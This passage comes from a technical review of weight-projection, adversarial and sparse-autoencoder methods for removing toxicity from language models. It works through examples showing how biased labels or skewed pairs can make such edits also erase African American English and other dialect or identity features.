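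4. Keep the top k directions and form P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ.
5. Replace the matrix W that holds the layer's value vectors with (I − P)W.

The subtraction in step 1 is meant to cancel whatever the two texts share, such as their topic. Centring keeps the edit from removing what all sentences have in common. This shared component, the vector μ, mostly reflects frequent words such as "the" and "and". When Uppaal and colleagues skipped centring, the edited model produced nonsense.

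The labels take effect in step 3. The direction v₁ is the unit vector v that maximizes ‖Tv‖², the sum of the squared components of the differences along v. Squaring discards signs, so swapping "toxic" and "non-toxic" within a pair has no effect. No step checks whether v₁ is related to toxicity. The method treats whatever differs most between the halves of the pairs as toxic, and that depends on which pairs are chosen.

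A small example shows how much this matters. Take the two-dimensional model from earlier, with insult on the horizontal axis and AAE on the vertical one, and suppose that there are three pairs in which the toxic text is higher by 2 on insult. For simplicity, leave out the centring. If the texts in each pair match in dialect, every row of T is (2, 0). Then v₁ = (1, 0), and the projection removes insult alone. Now suppose that the toxic texts also contain more AAE, by 0, 1 and 2. The rows are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2), which gives

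TᵀT = [12, 6; 6, 5].

The main eigenvector of this matrix, v₁, is now about (0.87, 0.50). Projecting it out moves a friendly AAE text from (0, 1) to about (−0.43, 0.75), so the text loses a quarter of its dialect coordinate. This happens even though every label in the example is correct, because the toxic texts contained more AAE than the texts they were paired with.

The number of directions to remove, k, is partly a judgement. Uppaal and colleagues began with ScreeNot, a statistical method for separating signal from noise in a matrix, capped at ten directions. With 50 pairs, it usually returned two or three and sometimes four or five. They then used cross-validation to choose k = 2 for GPT-2 medium and k = 10 for the four larger models. In GPT-2, the third and fourth directions seem to represent general topics such as politics, so a slightly larger k would have removed part of the model's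 ability to write about them. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that a poor selection can drastically harm a model.

On the 1,199 provocative prompts, ProFS reduced GPT-2 medium's mean Detoxify score from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Retraining with DPO lowered the score only to about 36.4%, even with 2,000 pairs. This comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, since Lee and colleagues trained on about 6,000 pairs before their model stopped improving.

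ProFS reduces toxicity more in some larger models than in others. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProFS lowered toxicity scores from 0.425 to 0.304 for Mistral 7B but only from 0.465 to 0.435 for OPT 6.7B. General ability hardly changed. In Uppaal and colleagues' own experiments, for example, Mistral's average on seven standard tests went from 64.2 to 63.6.

ProFS needs very little data. Toxicity fell noticeably with 50 pairs and began to fall with as few as five. As a result, a few hundred texts, generated with the help of one probe, can determine what the edit removes from the whole model.

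### REPO

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, reused the same dataset for a method that they call REPO. It trains the model instead of projecting anything out. A small network, the discriminator, looks at the representation of a single token and guesses whether it came from the toxic or the non-toxic half of a pair. The language model trains at the same time to make the discriminator fail. In outline, it minimises

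α × L_retain − (1 − α) × L_dom,

where L_dom is the discriminator's error, L_retain measures how far the model's predictions on non-toxic text have moved from the original model's, and α balances the two. The minus sign means that the language model does better when the discriminator does worse.

Perspective again scored the outputs. With REPO, GPT-2 medium's score on the provocative prompts fell from 0.513 to 0.206, and the score of Gemma 2B, a newer model from Google, fell from 0.486 to 0.215. REPO was also harder to undo than DPO. After further training on ten toxic examples, GPT-2 medium's score rose to 0.294 with REPO and 0.357 with DPO. However, Lee and colleagues had measured 0.453, not 0.513, for unmodified GPT-2 medium with the same prompts and classifier, so scores from separate papers don't compare well.

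In GPT-2 small, the method left perplexity on Wikipedia at about 28 but raised perplexity on the toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8, as intended. Harmless text that resembles those continuations might also become harder to predict. The tests of general ability used Wikipedia text and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and none included African American English or casual speech.

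Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues call REPO "detector-agnostic" because its training never optimises against Perspective. The description holds for Perspective, but the discriminator learns from continuations steered by a probe trained on Jigsaw's labels. The paper also defends the artificial pairs by arguing that a shared prompt keeps topic and length from confounding the comparison. Matching does help, as the example with three pairs shows, but it controls only for features that the prompt fixes. The toxic continuation of a Wikipedia prompt can still be more casual as well as more hostile.

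One of their side experiments is relevant to projection. GPT-2 small's score fell from 0.51 to 0.24 when the discriminator could use only linear combinations of the representation, and to 0.19 when the discriminator was slightly more complex. This suggests that directions capture most, but not all, of what separates the halves.

### GloSS and its word list

Duan and colleagues built on ProFS but criticized it for treating each layer separately. In GPT-2 medium, the top direction in a middle layer promoted swear words, while the top directions in the earliest and last layers promoted unrelated words or punctuation. They therefore designed GloSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression) to find one subspace to use across layers. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, a later version with newer models, the same team also explains why they did not simply delete toxic value vectors like those Lee and colleagues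 had found. Silencing the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the Detoxify score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model, because the remaining vectors could still combine to produce toxic text.

GloSS begins like ProFS, with differences between toxic and non-toxic texts, centring and singular value decomposition. This gives several candidate directions for each layer. The new step is a vocabulary readout for every candidate, which GloSS compares with a list of bad words:

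score(v) = |T_v ∩ B| / m.

Here T_v is the set of m tokens that v promotes most, and B is the list. If 6 of a direction's top 20 tokens are on the list, its score is 0.3. GloSS keeps only the candidates whose score exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. It then combines them into one subspace using principal component analysis and projects that subspace out of the feed-forward weights in every layer it edits.

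*Projecting Out the Malice* uses the list only to rank candidate directions and notes that any other toxicity signal could replace it. But the ranking determines which directions are removed, because candidates below the cut-off are left out of the final subspace. A direction that promotes contempt without obscenity, such as the one in GPT-2 with "delusional, hypocritical, arrogant" among its top tokens, would probably score close to zero and stay in the model. One that mixes swearing with other features of casual speech would probably score above the cut-off and be removed. The list therefore relies on offensive words, as the classifiers do.

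Neither version of the GloSS paper names the source of its 500 pairs. The later one says it follows ProFS, and its DPO comparison follows Lee and colleagues' set-up, so the pairs most likely come from Lee and colleagues. If so, GloSS depends on Jigsaw's labels through the pairs and on the word list through the ranking.

The table gives mean Detoxify scores on the provocative prompts for four recent models. "No ranking" is GloSS without the word-list step. "Random" removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, all perpendicular to the toxic subspace.

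| Model | Original | ProFS | GloSS | No ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.283 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.248 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.305 | 0.413 |

On a second set of English prompts, which tend to be longer, the reductions were larger still, from 0.614 to 0.134 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.643 to 0.161 for Llama 3.1. The word list clearly contributes, since without it GloSS does no better than ProFS in three of the four models. The list also seems to protect the rest of the model, as Qwen3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 10.6 to 11.4 with the ranking step and to 15.2 without it.

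Similar scores are possible without editing the weights. When Duan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B check its own output for harm and try again if necessary, it scored 0.243, slightly better than with GloSS.

The random control rules out the possibility that removing any few directions lowers toxicity by damaging the model, but it provides little evidence about what else the chosen directions contain. In Qwen3-8B, the toxic subspace has 8 of 4,096 dimensions. A random subspace of that size captures on average only about 0.2% of the squared length of any given direction, so it would miss dialect or casual swearing just as it misses toxicity. A stronger control would take directions from pairs that differ in swearing or dialect but not in hostility. If removing those directions lowered the Detoxify score as much, the method's success would have little to do with hostility.

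The later version describes its Llama 3.1 subspace with the same top tokens that the 2025 version listed for OPT, and its Gemma 2 subspace with those the 2025 version listed for Mistral. Models with different vocabularies are very unlikely to produce identical lists, so this is probably a copying error. It doesn't affect the toxicity scores, but it leaves unclear what GloSS removed from Llama 3.1.

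### Sparse autoencoders

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, needed no pairs to find their directions. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's representation x as a combination of a small number of active features:

h = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x ≈ W_dec h + b_dec.

The autoencoder has about 25,000 features for GPT-2 small and either 16,000 or 65,000 for Gemma 2 2B, far more than there are numbers in the representation. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec. Training the autoencoder requires no toxicity labels, because it is trained only to reconstruct x with few features active at once.

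Goyal and colleagues decided which features were toxic after the autoencoder had been trained. They wrote a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms, ran it through the autoencoder and noted which features responded most strongly or to the most tokens. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant ones, which left three to eight in each layer they studied. Because these terms take the place of a labelled dataset, they would never have inspected a feature that responds to contempt but not to rude words.

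The features were suppressed by steering or by ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero. Steering can apply to every token, or only to inputs or tokens where the feature is active. Selective steering avoids changing text unrelated to the feature, but friendly swearing would presumably activate the feature too.

Goyal and colleagues used Detoxify to help choose the direction as well as to score the result. When steering every token, they tried the features one at a time and reported the one that reduced toxicity most. Gemma's toxicity score fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, with little loss of fluency. GPT-2 small's score fell almost to zero, but by then nearly all its output was incoherent. Ablation reduced toxicity less, by about 0.14 in GPT-2 small and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma.

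Goyal and colleagues also checked whether steering preserved a model's knowledge of toxic language. They asked a steered, instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful. They judged its answers similar to those of the unsteered model, except that some offensive words were censored or garbled. The evidence is a handful of examples without a score, but it suggests that a model can lose some of its ability to write a word and still explain it.

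They acknowledge that their definition of toxicity is narrow, covering English profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks. They also warn that annotator bias in toxicity detectors could cause harmless profanity to be removed, and recommend that people review the results.

Larger autoencoders might help, since they tend to split one broad feature into several narrower ones, and one of these might respond only to hostile swearing. Goyal and colleagues, however, treated this splitting as a problem. Steering with a feature from the larger Gemma autoencoder left toxicity 0.062 higher on average, and they recovered most of the difference by adding the split features back together.

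### Where each method uses labels

During tuning, researchers choose the number of directions, the layers and the strength after looking at results, so a classifier that scores those results can influence an edit even if it had no part in finding the directions. The table shows the four places where a source of labels can enter a method. "Indirectly" means that the method inherits the source through the pairs of Lee and colleagues.

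| Method | Training a probe | Building pairs | Ranking or choosing directions | Tuning and grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT subspace, Wang and colleagues | None used to find directions | Human labels or Perspective scores select the sentences; a debiased classifier masks words | Reconstruction error, then trial and error | Classifiers trained on BERT's vectors |
| Probe subtraction, Lee and colleagues | Jigsaw's comment labels | Not needed for subtraction; the probe guides the toxic half of the pairs for DPO | Similarity to the probe | Perplexity sets the strength; Perspective grades |
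| ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues | Jigsaw's labels, indirectly | Lee and colleagues' pairs | Size of the difference between the halves; no further labels | Cross-validation sets k; Detoxify grades |
| REPO, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Jigsaw's labels, indirectly | Lee and colleagues' pairs | None; a discriminator learns from the pairs | Perspective |
| GloSS, *Projecting Out the Malice* | Probably Jigsaw's labels, indirectly | Source not named; probably Lee and colleagues' pairs | Bad-words list | Detoxify |
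| Sparse autoencoders, Goyal and colleagues | None | None, except to train the methods used for comparison | Hand-written list of offensive terms, then a manual check | Detoxify, which also picks the best feature |

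## The case that projection carries classifier bias into the model

Chaima Njeh, Haïfa Nakouri and Fehmi Jaafar of the Quebec University at Chicoutimi objected to ProFS in *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (April 2025). They argue that ProFS relies on a toxicity classifier to label the examples used to build its filter, so the classifier's errors carry over into the filter. They add that a toxic subspace may also hold neutral or important information.

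The three researchers were promoting a rival method, in which a separate model rewrites a chatbot's answers. Their method is also vulnerable to scoring errors, because it rewrites only answers whose toxicity or jailbreaking score exceeds a threshold. But each of those errors affects one answer, while an error in a projection affects everything the model writes.

Their experiments don't test the objection, because they didn't compare dialects or identity terms and only approximated ProFS, using embeddings from an outside provider. They treated every model as available only through an online service, although Uppaal and colleagues had already edited Mistral 7B directly. The rewriting model and the approximation had nearly equal toxicity scores on GPT-4 (0.34 and 0.35) and Mistral (0.31 and 0.32), and the approximation scored lower on Gemma (0.40 and 0.34). The objection is also slightly wrong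 about how the labels reach ProFS, which is through the probe that Lee and colleagues used to write the toxic half of their pairs.

In 2021, Xu and colleagues tested four detoxification methods and attributed the resulting bias to the labelled data rather than to any one technique. If they are right, projection should inherit the bias too, and a short derivation shows how it could.

### From labels to a direction

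Suppose that a model represents a text as

h = tT + ga.

T is 1 if the text is truly toxic and 0 otherwise. The marker a is 1 if the text is in AAE, or contains a particular identity term, and 0 otherwise. The directions t and g have length 1 and are perpendicular, so toxicity and the marker do not overlap in the model. This assumption favours projection, because if the directions overlapped, removing even a perfect toxicity direction would remove some of the marker.

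Now a classifier flags some of the texts. A simple way to find a toxic direction is to average the representations of the flagged texts and subtract the average of the unflagged ones. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the share of ones, so the flagged texts have the average tP(T | flagged) + gP(a | flagged). Here P(T | flagged) is the share of flagged texts that are truly toxic, and P(a | flagged) is the share that carry the marker. Subtracting the same expression for the unflagged texts gives

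d = t[P(T | flagged) − P(T | unflagged)] + g[P(a | flagged) − P(a | unflagged)].

The second bracket is zero only if the marker is equally common among flagged and unflagged texts. Otherwise the direction tilts towards g, and projecting it out removes part of the marker, even though the model represents toxicity and the marker completely separately.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, there are 500 AAE texts and 500 others, and 20% of each group is truly toxic. The classifier correctly flags 90% of the toxic texts in both groups, but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless AAE texts and 5% of the other harmless texts. Those false-positive rates are close to the 26.0% and 4.5% that Sap and colleagues measured for one of their classifiers.

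| | AAE | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless, flagged | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Toxic, not flagged | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 280 | 380 | 660 |

Of the 320 flagged texts, 56% are toxic and 66% are in AAE. Of the 680 unflagged texts, 3% are toxic and 43% are in AAE. The direction is therefore about

d = 0.53t + 0.23g.

The cosine similarity between d and g is 0.40. The next table gives the coordinates of each kind of text, toxicity first and dialect second, after scaling d to length 1 and projecting it out.

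| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, AAE | (0, 1) | (−0.36, 0.84) |
| Toxic, AAE | (1, 1) | (−0.21, 0.48) |
| Toxic, other | (1, 0) | (0.16, −0.36) |
| Harmless, other | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The harmless AAE text loses about 16% of its dialect component, which is the square of the cosine. It also moves to −0.36 on the toxicity axis, where no text was before the edit. The toxic AAE text loses more than half of its dialect component. The toxic text in the other group keeps 16% of its toxicity, so the biased labels also make the filter worse at removing toxicity.

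The size of the loss depends on how strongly the model represents dialect. Projection based on the same flags would remove 43% of the dialect component if AAE moved a representation twice as far as toxicity does, and 4% if AAE moved it half as far.

Steering along the same direction would change the harmless AAE text more, moving it from (0, 1) to (−0.92, 0.60) at a strength of 1.

Many methods remove more than one direction. A difference in means yields only one, but singular value decomposition yields a second whenever the differences between texts vary in both toxicity and dialect. This example has only two dimensions, so removing both directions deletes the dialect component along with everything else. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and its second direction need not be dialect. Still, the more directions a method removes, the more likely it is that one of them mostly encodes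 a marker.

### An even-handed classifier

In the example, the whole tilt comes from the uneven false positives, because AAE makes up half of the toxic texts and half of the harmless ones. A fairer classifier does not solve the problem if the sample itself is skewed.

Suppose that the classifier makes errors at the same rates for AAE and other texts. Whether it flags a text then depends only on whether the text is toxic, and the second bracket becomes

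[P(T | flagged) − P(T | unflagged)] × [P(a | toxic) − P(a | harmless)].

The first factor also multiplies t, so it changes the length of d but not its angle. The direction is proportional to

t + g[P(a | toxic) − P(a | harmless)].

If the marker is more common in the toxic texts than in the harmless ones, the direction tilts towards it by the same angle whether the classifier makes many errors or none.

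For example, researchers might gather their 1,000 texts by searching for swear words and find that 40% of the AAE texts are toxic, compared with 10% of the others. AAE then accounts for 80% of the toxic texts (200 of 250) and 40% of the harmless ones (300 of 750). With perfect labels, the direction is t + 0.4g, and projecting it out removes about 14% of the dialect component, almost as much as the biased classifier removed from a balanced sample. Combining the skewed sample with the biased classifier from the first example raises the loss to 34%, more than the sum of the two separate losses.

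The argument is much weaker for a rare identity term than for a dialect that appears in many of the toxic texts, unless the researchers collected their data around that term. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, "gay" appeared in 60 of the 1,000 toxic comments and 40 of the 9,000 harmless ones. Those shares differ by 0.056, so projecting out the difference in means would remove only about 0.3% of that word's component.

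### Consistent errors in paired data

Uppaal and colleagues assume that the two halves of a ProFS pair share a context and differ only in toxicity, common words and random noise. A dialect difference that recurs across the pairs violates this assumption, and collecting more pairs of the same kind only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

Uppaal and colleagues also report that ProFS works almost equally well after they swap the labels in half of the pairs. The method is therefore robust to confusion about which text in a pair is toxic, but this doesn't help when neither text is. A pair that matches a harmless AAE tweet with a WAE version contributes the same dialect difference whichever of the two is labeled "toxic".

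### Contaminated directions in real models

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a confounding topic planted in the data would enter a steering direction. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example instructions into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, while in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

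With the skewed data, a difference-in-means direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the planted topic. Its score on AxBench, which combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers removed the topic from the direction, the score recovered to 0.583, so the topic had caused the drop. They added their directions to the model instead of projecting them out, but by the same geometry as before, projecting out a direction with that cosine would remove 72% of the topic component.

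The experiment is good evidence that the second bracket operates in real models, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is for toxicity data, because the 90% skew is severe and the experiment involved topic rather than dialect.

Work on removing gender stereotypes provides a closer parallel to projection. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) gave Llama models sentences about people in various jobs and recorded whether the model continued with "he" or "she". Each job had one score for its stereotypical association with men (high for "plumber") and another for what the word itself conveys about gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They wanted to remove the stereotype and keep the factual information about gender.

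Spectral attribute removal, one of the methods tested, projects out the directions that vary with the unwanted concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to projecting out the difference in means. In Llama 3 8B, the projection removed most of the stereotype's effect, but also most of the model's use of factual gender. Before the projection, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98; afterward, it multiplied them by 0.87. For a one-point rise in the factual score, the multiplier fell from 19.02 to 3.50.

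Holstege and colleagues reduced the loss with a projection designed to preserve a second, specified kind of information. It left the factual figure at 13.43 and reduced the stereotype figure to 0.82. But someone has to label the information to preserve, and the researchers report that their method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where ProFS makes many of its edits.

The toxic directions themselves may also include content that isn't toxic. Lee and colleagues found that the third main direction shared by GPT-2's 128 most toxic value vectors promoted "girlfriends" and several words for women's bodies. They note that this direction is gendered and attribute that to the dataset and the model. Much of the abuse in the training comments may well be sexual abuse of women, so the direction may be partly about abuse, but removing it could still make it harder for the model to discuss women's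 health.

### Probes that use more than they need

A difference in means picks up a marker because the marker is more common on one side. A trained probe is able to ignore a marker that adds nothing to its accuracy, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can still use one, even under ideal conditions.

Their proof concerns a probe for a concept that someone wants to remove, which here would be toxicity. It assumes the following:

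- The representation keeps the concept's features separate from all others.
- The concept's features alone are enough for a linear probe to classify every example correctly.
- Training maximizes the margin, which is the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples, and the boundary passes through the origin.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of a clean probe, which uses only the concept's features, some other feature also separates the two classes.

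Under these conditions, the trained probe always gives the other feature some weight. Tilting a clean probe slightly towards that feature moves the nearest examples away from the boundary. More distant examples may move closer, but they stay farther from the boundary than the nearest ones, so the margin grows.

Four invented texts show the effect. Toxicity is positive for toxic texts and negative for harmless ones, and dialect is 1 for AAE and −1 for WAE.

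| Text | Toxicity | Dialect | Distance from boundary, clean probe | Distance from boundary, trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Severe insult | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Blunt but harmless remark | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Friendly greeting | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only toxicity classifies all four texts correctly, with a margin of 1. The probe with the largest margin, 1.41, weights toxicity and dialect equally, so projecting out its direction removes half of the dialect component. Every label is correct. AAE is equally common among the toxic and harmless texts, so a difference in means would have found the pure toxicity direction. The largest-margin probe gives weight to dialect only because dialect happens to separate the two borderline texts.

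*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, projects out its weights, trains another probe on what remains and repeats. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the probe uses features other than the target concept, the first projection damages those features or mixes them with the concept, and later projections cannot undo this. Repeating the process can eventually destroy everything correlated with the concept.

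They then tested the method without imposing the assumptions of the proof. Each experiment paired a main task with a concept to remove:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | Does one sentence contradict the other? | Words of negation, such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race, estimated partly from dialect |
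| Synthetic sentences | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Length of the sentence |

For each task, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, such as tweets by white authors only, so it did not use the concept. Removing the concept should therefore have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. They also varied how often the task and concept labels matched in the data used for the removal, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

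Whenever the labels were correlated, the removal cut the classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing on MultiNLI and to below 60% on both Twitter datasets. In the Twitter-AAE experiment, removing information about race thus also removed most of what the classifier needed to recognise sentiment. When the labels were uncorrelated, accuracy on MultiNLI did not collapse.

Stopping the removal early did not reliably fix the problem. In the synthetic data, with labels that matched 80% of the time, when the main task's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points. This shift was larger than before the removal started, because the projections had mixed sentence length into the features that the classifier relied on.

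A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether it has found the intended concept. Some of the representations in these experiments did not contain the concept, yet probes still predicted it better than chance, and their accuracy rose with the correlation. The 94% accuracy of Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe therefore does not by itself show that the probe found toxicity.

The results don't transfer directly to detoxification. A probe with 94% accuracy misclassifies some examples, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. But it is even clearer why an imperfect probe would use correlated features, since they can reduce its errors. The number of projections is a more important difference. *LEACE* (2023), which proposes a gentler alternative, reports that iterative nullspace projection often has to delete several dozen dimensions, and that applying it to many layers of a language model turns the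 output into gibberish. ProFS deletes between two and ten dimensions per layer, and its output stays fluent. The experiments therefore support the claim that a removed direction will contain correlated features, but they probably exaggerate the damage.

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which, like REPO, trains a model against a probe. This reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's reliance on negation words in MultiNLI, and it made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets. They suspect that any method built on a probe will have similar problems. They suggest instead rewriting texts so that only the concept changes, which is also the idea behind paired data.

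### What the argument assumes

The derivation treats dialect as a single direction in the model, which recent work suggests is at least a workable approximation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with between 14 and 70 billion parameters. It computed a dialect direction by averaging the differences between the models' representations of 7,000 AAE tweets and their standard English versions. Adding this direction to four layers made the models more likely to continue AAE text in AAE, and worked better than prompting or fine-tuning. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a similar contrast between dialects to find a direction for race. If dialect and race share a direction, a filter that removes part of one may also affect the other.

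A direction that can change a model's dialect may not contain all of the model's information about that dialect. AAE includes distinctive spellings, verb forms and sentence structures, which a model may represent along several directions or nonlinearly. If so, projecting out one tilted direction would remove a smaller share of the dialect information than the worked example suggests. The share would also be smaller for methods such as ProFS, which edit weights and leave in place the dialect information already carried forward from the user's prompt and earlier layers.

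The argument also requires the marker to correlate with the labels in the data that produce the direction, and a classifier's bias on Twitter doesn't establish that. If AAE is absent from both halves of the Wikipedia-based pairs that ProFS uses, the second bracket is zero for AAE. If the probe that steered the toxic half had the same tilt as the direction in the worked example, each unit of push towards toxicity would come with 0.43 units towards AAE. A push that slight probably wouldn't make GPT-2 write AAE after a sentence from Wikipedia, and would more easily produce casual swearing.

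## The case that projection separates toxicity from topic and dialect

Defenders of projection reply that using paired texts guards against this contamination. Both texts in a ProFS pair continue the same Wikipedia sentence, so subtracting one from the other should cancel what they share, such as topic. Centring then protects the most common features of language, and the edit removes only a few directions. Uppaal and colleagues express this reasoning as a statistical model, which makes its assumptions easier to test.

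### The factor model

The model treats a sentence's vector as a sum of parts. For the toxic text x⁺ and the non-toxic text x⁻ in a pair,

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cc + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cc + u⁻.

The vector μ is the component that all sentences share, and a⁺ and a⁻ give its strength in each text. The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f gives the amount of each one in this pair. C and c do the same for context. The last terms, u⁺ and u⁻, are random noise. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

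x⁺ − x⁻ = (a⁺ − a⁻)μ + Bf + (u⁺ − u⁻).

The context term cancels because both texts contain the same amount of it. Centring removes the μ term, leaving only toxicity and noise. Without noise, singular value decomposition would recover the toxic subspace exactly, except for any part of it that lies along μ. Noise adds some error. In the simplest case, with one toxic direction and independent noise, the bound on this error is proportional to 1/√N + 1/√D for N pairs and D dimensions. In GPT-2 medium, using 500 pairs instead of 50 would cut the bound by more than half.

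The estimate is stable in practice. Uppaal and colleagues computed the subspace from separate samples of 50 and 500 pairs, and both results closely matched the subspace from another sample of 500. ProFS therefore finds a repeatable difference between the two halves of the data.

But the model has no term for a difference that is consistent and harmless, so if the toxic texts are regularly more casual, casual style counts as part of Bf. The subspace depends heavily on the pairs. When Uppaal and colleagues gave ProFS 500 pairs of better and worse chatbot answers, with the better ones written by GPT-4, the same algebra removed something quite different from toxicity. The edited Mistral 7B beat the original in 78.2% of comparisons, according to GPT-4o mini.

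The toxicity pairs don't fully meet the assumption of a shared context either. In one of the four pairs printed in the paper, the prompt is about a television advertisement. The non-toxic continuation mentions Donald Trump Jr. and an interview on Fox and Friends, while the toxic one mentions the rapper Snoop Doggy Dogg and includes a sexual insult. Subtraction can't cancel the topic because it differs between the two, politics in the first and hip-hop in the second. In two other pairs, the supposedly toxic text contains no abuse. One recommends a "very good episode" of a series, and the other is about netball. Four examples can't establish how common such pairs are, but the researchers note that some of the toxic half is not entirely toxic.

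### What centring and a small subspace protect

Uppaal and colleagues tested centring by leaving it out. The toxicity scores here come from Detoxify.

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| ProFS with centring | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without centring | 9.9% | 94.9 |

Given "The quick brown fox", the centred model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", while the other model produced "urchin" and a garbled Latin name. The other model's toxicity score was much lower only because nonsense rarely contains recognisable insults.

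This is the best evidence that removing a direction from the differences protects that direction from the edit. But centring protects only one direction, an average over continuations of Wikipedia sentences. AAE shares the frequent words that dominate this average, so centring helps preserve both AAE and WAE. Spellings and verb forms that are common in AAE but rare on Wikipedia would contribute little to the average, so centring would do little to protect them.

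The results also depend on which layers are edited. Editing layers 15 to 24 gave the headline toxicity score of 26.8%, whereas editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6% and perplexity to 38.4. (The paper gives the first edited layer as the 11th in one place and the 15th in another, but the scores match the 15th.) Leaving the early layers unedited should help preserve dialect if, as Uppaal and colleagues suggest, those layers handle more basic features of language.

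Projection removes only two of 1,024 directions in GPT-2 medium and ten of 4,096 in Mistral 7B. A model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, should be almost unaffected, because there is no reason for chemistry content to differ between the two halves of the pairs. Dialect and casual speech are more likely to be affected if they do differ, since the decomposition is designed to find such differences.

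After ProFS, Mistral 7B could still discuss the history of a swear word and explain why a list of offensive words, including the n-word, can hurt people. This evidence comes from only two prompts, but it suggests that projection reduces a model's tendency to use such words without erasing its knowledge of them.

### Why ProFS tolerates swapped labels

Uppaal and colleagues also compared how wrong labels affect ProFS and DPO by swapping "toxic" and "non-toxic" in a growing share of 500 pairs.

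| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

With half the labels wrong, DPO left the model slightly more toxic than it had been before training, while ProFS worked almost as well as before. The reason is algebraic. Write tᵢ for the difference between the two texts in pair i. The directions that ProFS removes are the main eigenvectors of

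TᵀT = t₁t₁ᵀ + t₂t₂ᵀ + … + t_Nt_Nᵀ.

Swapping the labels turns tᵢ into −tᵢ, but (−tᵢ)(−tᵢ)ᵀ equals tᵢtᵢᵀ, so the matrix and its eigenvectors stay the same. The labels can still affect centring, because μ is the average of the texts labelled non-toxic. This may explain the small rise at 50%, although the rise is also within the variation between runs. DPO's first training step roughly averages the signed differences, so mislabelled pairs cancel correctly labelled ones.

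Uppaal and colleagues present this as an advantage in a task where annotators often disagree. It helps when annotators mix up the two texts in a pair, but not when they mistake a harmless AAE tweet for a toxic one, because the differences between that tweet and its partner still enter the matrix. Classifier bias causes the same problem by changing which texts get paired and how they differ.

### 500 pairs, 100 of which also differ in dialect

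An invented example makes the distinction concrete. Suppose that there are 500 pairs, and in each one the toxic text is higher by 1 on a toxicity axis. In 100 of them it is also higher by 1 on a dialect axis. Centring removes neither difference. The rows of T are then 400 copies of (1, 0) and 100 copies of (1, 1), which gives

TᵀT = [500, 100; 100, 100].

The first eigenvector is about (0.97, 0.23), so its cosine with the dialect axis is 0.23. Projecting out this direction alone removes only about 5% of the dialect component (the square of the cosine), which supports the defence. The second eigenvector is about (−0.23, 0.97). The two eigenvectors span both axes, so removing both deletes dialect completely. Swapping the labels in any number of pairs changes neither result.

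The outcome depends on how the pairs differ, as a few variations on the example show.

| How the 500 pairs differ | Dialect removed with the first direction | Dialect removed with the first two |
|---|---|---|
| All in toxicity; in 100, the toxic text also has more AAE | 5% | 100% |
| The same, with half the labels swapped | 5% | 100% |
| 400 in toxicity only; 100 in dialect only | 0% | 100% |
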